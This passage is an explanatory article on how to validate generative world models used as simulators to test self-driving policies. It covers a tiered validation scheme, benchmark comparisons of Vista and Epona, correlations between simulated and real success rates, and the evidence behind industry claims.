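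People can judge whether a reaction looks plausible, but not how often it would happen. With the same image, map and path, BirdDreams produced a collision with one random seed and none with another. A tester needs to know whether the collision happens in 1% of such cases or 30%, but Seo and colleagues don't compare the model's frequencies with real ones. The participants were asked only about vehicles, so the result is weak evidence about pedestrians, such as a child behind a van.

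### Checks before a verdict counts

In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) propose a sequence of checks for any world model used to test policies. Engineers build an ordinary simulator from known physics and can measure its errors against recordings. A generative model learns its behaviour from data, so it needs testing as much as the driver does. The team adapted the checks from established rules for approving safety-critical simulators, and a model must pass each level before moving to the next.

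| Level | Evidence required | Tested on Vista and Epona? |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | Coherent, stable video | Yes |
| L1: action-robust | Different commands lead to correspondingly different videos | Yes |
| L2: envelope-declared | Stated conditions and a time limit within which reactions match reality, and refusal to judge outside them | Only a time limit for following commands |
| L3: failure-attributable | A method of telling the simulator's failures from the driver's | No |
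| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Measured correlation with real results under the stated conditions | No |

The refusal at L2 addresses the counterfactual problem most directly. If the training data contained hardly any cars speeding past parked vans in the rain, the simulator would have to return no verdict on a policy that did so, rather than report a safe pass. One way to detect such cases is to run several models and check whether they disagree, as NEUBAY does to decide when to end a rollout. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that no reliable general method exists yet.

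Tests of the lower levels used 400 nuScenes clips and covered Vista and Epona, the model that DreamerAD builds on. A separate network estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from each video.

| Measurement | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| FVD with features more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Made the commanded manoeuvre (chance: 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
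| Average path error | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Ended within 3 m of the commanded position | 8% | 28% |
| Time before the average path error passed 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista had the better images, but Epona followed driving commands far more closely, so choosing a simulator by FVD would have selected the worse one for testing a driver. The difference in FVD is small, though the difference in its motion-sensitive version is not. The result shows that a model with better images can follow commands less closely. Because it comes from only two models, which differ in design, size and training data, it doesn't show how often this happens or why. Neither model stayed within the limit of 1.8 metres, half the width of an American lane, for the four seconds that NAVSIM scores.

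Oefinger and colleagues define L1 as a world that responds to the policy's actions, but the L1 measurements cover only the car's own movement. A model could pass them even if every other driver in its world ignored the car.

### Agreement with the road

The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* recommends judging a simulator by whether it ranks policies correctly and estimates their values accurately. This applies value equivalence to testing, since the video may contain any errors that don't change the ranking or the value estimates.

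Robot researchers can check this fairly easily, because a robot arm can repeat a task many times and fail safely. *ProWorld* (2026) compared success rates in a generated world with those in the real world for 12 combinations of policy and task. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would mean that all the results lay on a rising straight line. Two other world models, Cosmos 3 Nano and Ctrl-World, reached 0.67 and 0.33.

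A high correlation can still hide a bias. The line that best fits ProWorld's results is

$$\text{generated success} = 0.82 \times \text{real success} + 10.5,$$

in percentage points, so a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed about 19% of the time. Without recordings of failures in the training data, the figure would be 26%, though the correlation was nearly as high, at 0.93. A world model trained mainly on competent human drivers could flatter bad driving policies in the same way.

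Checking a driving simulator against crashes takes a lot of driving data because crashes are rare. Suppose one policy crashes once every 529,000 miles, the American average for police-reported crashes, and another crashes half as often. Each would need to drive about 25 million miles to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Developers can use more frequent events instead, such as hard braking, but they must then show that these events predict crashes.

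Open-loop scores are easier to obtain than closed-loop scores but are an imperfect substitute for them. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares driving systems' published NAVSIM scores with their scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. Oefinger and colleagues cite it as part of their evidence that open-loop measures only partly track closed-loop results. comma.ai's recovery tests also suggest this. Because Bench2Drive is simulated, even perfect agreement with it would not establish that open-loop scores predict performance on real roads.

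Likewise, KE:SAI's policy scores higher than the Alpamayo models in AlpaSim, but that doesn't show whether AlpaSim's rankings would hold on real roads. NVIDIA has also connected OmniDreams to AlpaSim, with Alpamayo 1 as the driver. OmniDreams and NuRec rank four policies in the same order, which makes an error peculiar to one kind of image less likely, but both could still simulate traffic incorrectly in the same way.

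Wayve claims that results from GAIA-3 match results on real roads. According to EVMagz, this claim is based on early internal tests. To check it, an outsider would need to know the correlation, how many policies Wayve compared, how far each drove on real roads and what counted as a failure. Waymo's announcement of its world model did not compare simulated results with road results.

Xiaomi has published more, reporting that its simulator and road tests ranked six versions of its policy in the same order. This match is unlikely to be luck because there are 720 possible orders. But if each version was clearly better than the one before, even a crude simulator could have ranked them correctly. A harder test would compare two policies that drive about equally well in ordinary traffic, only one of which slows down for parked vans.
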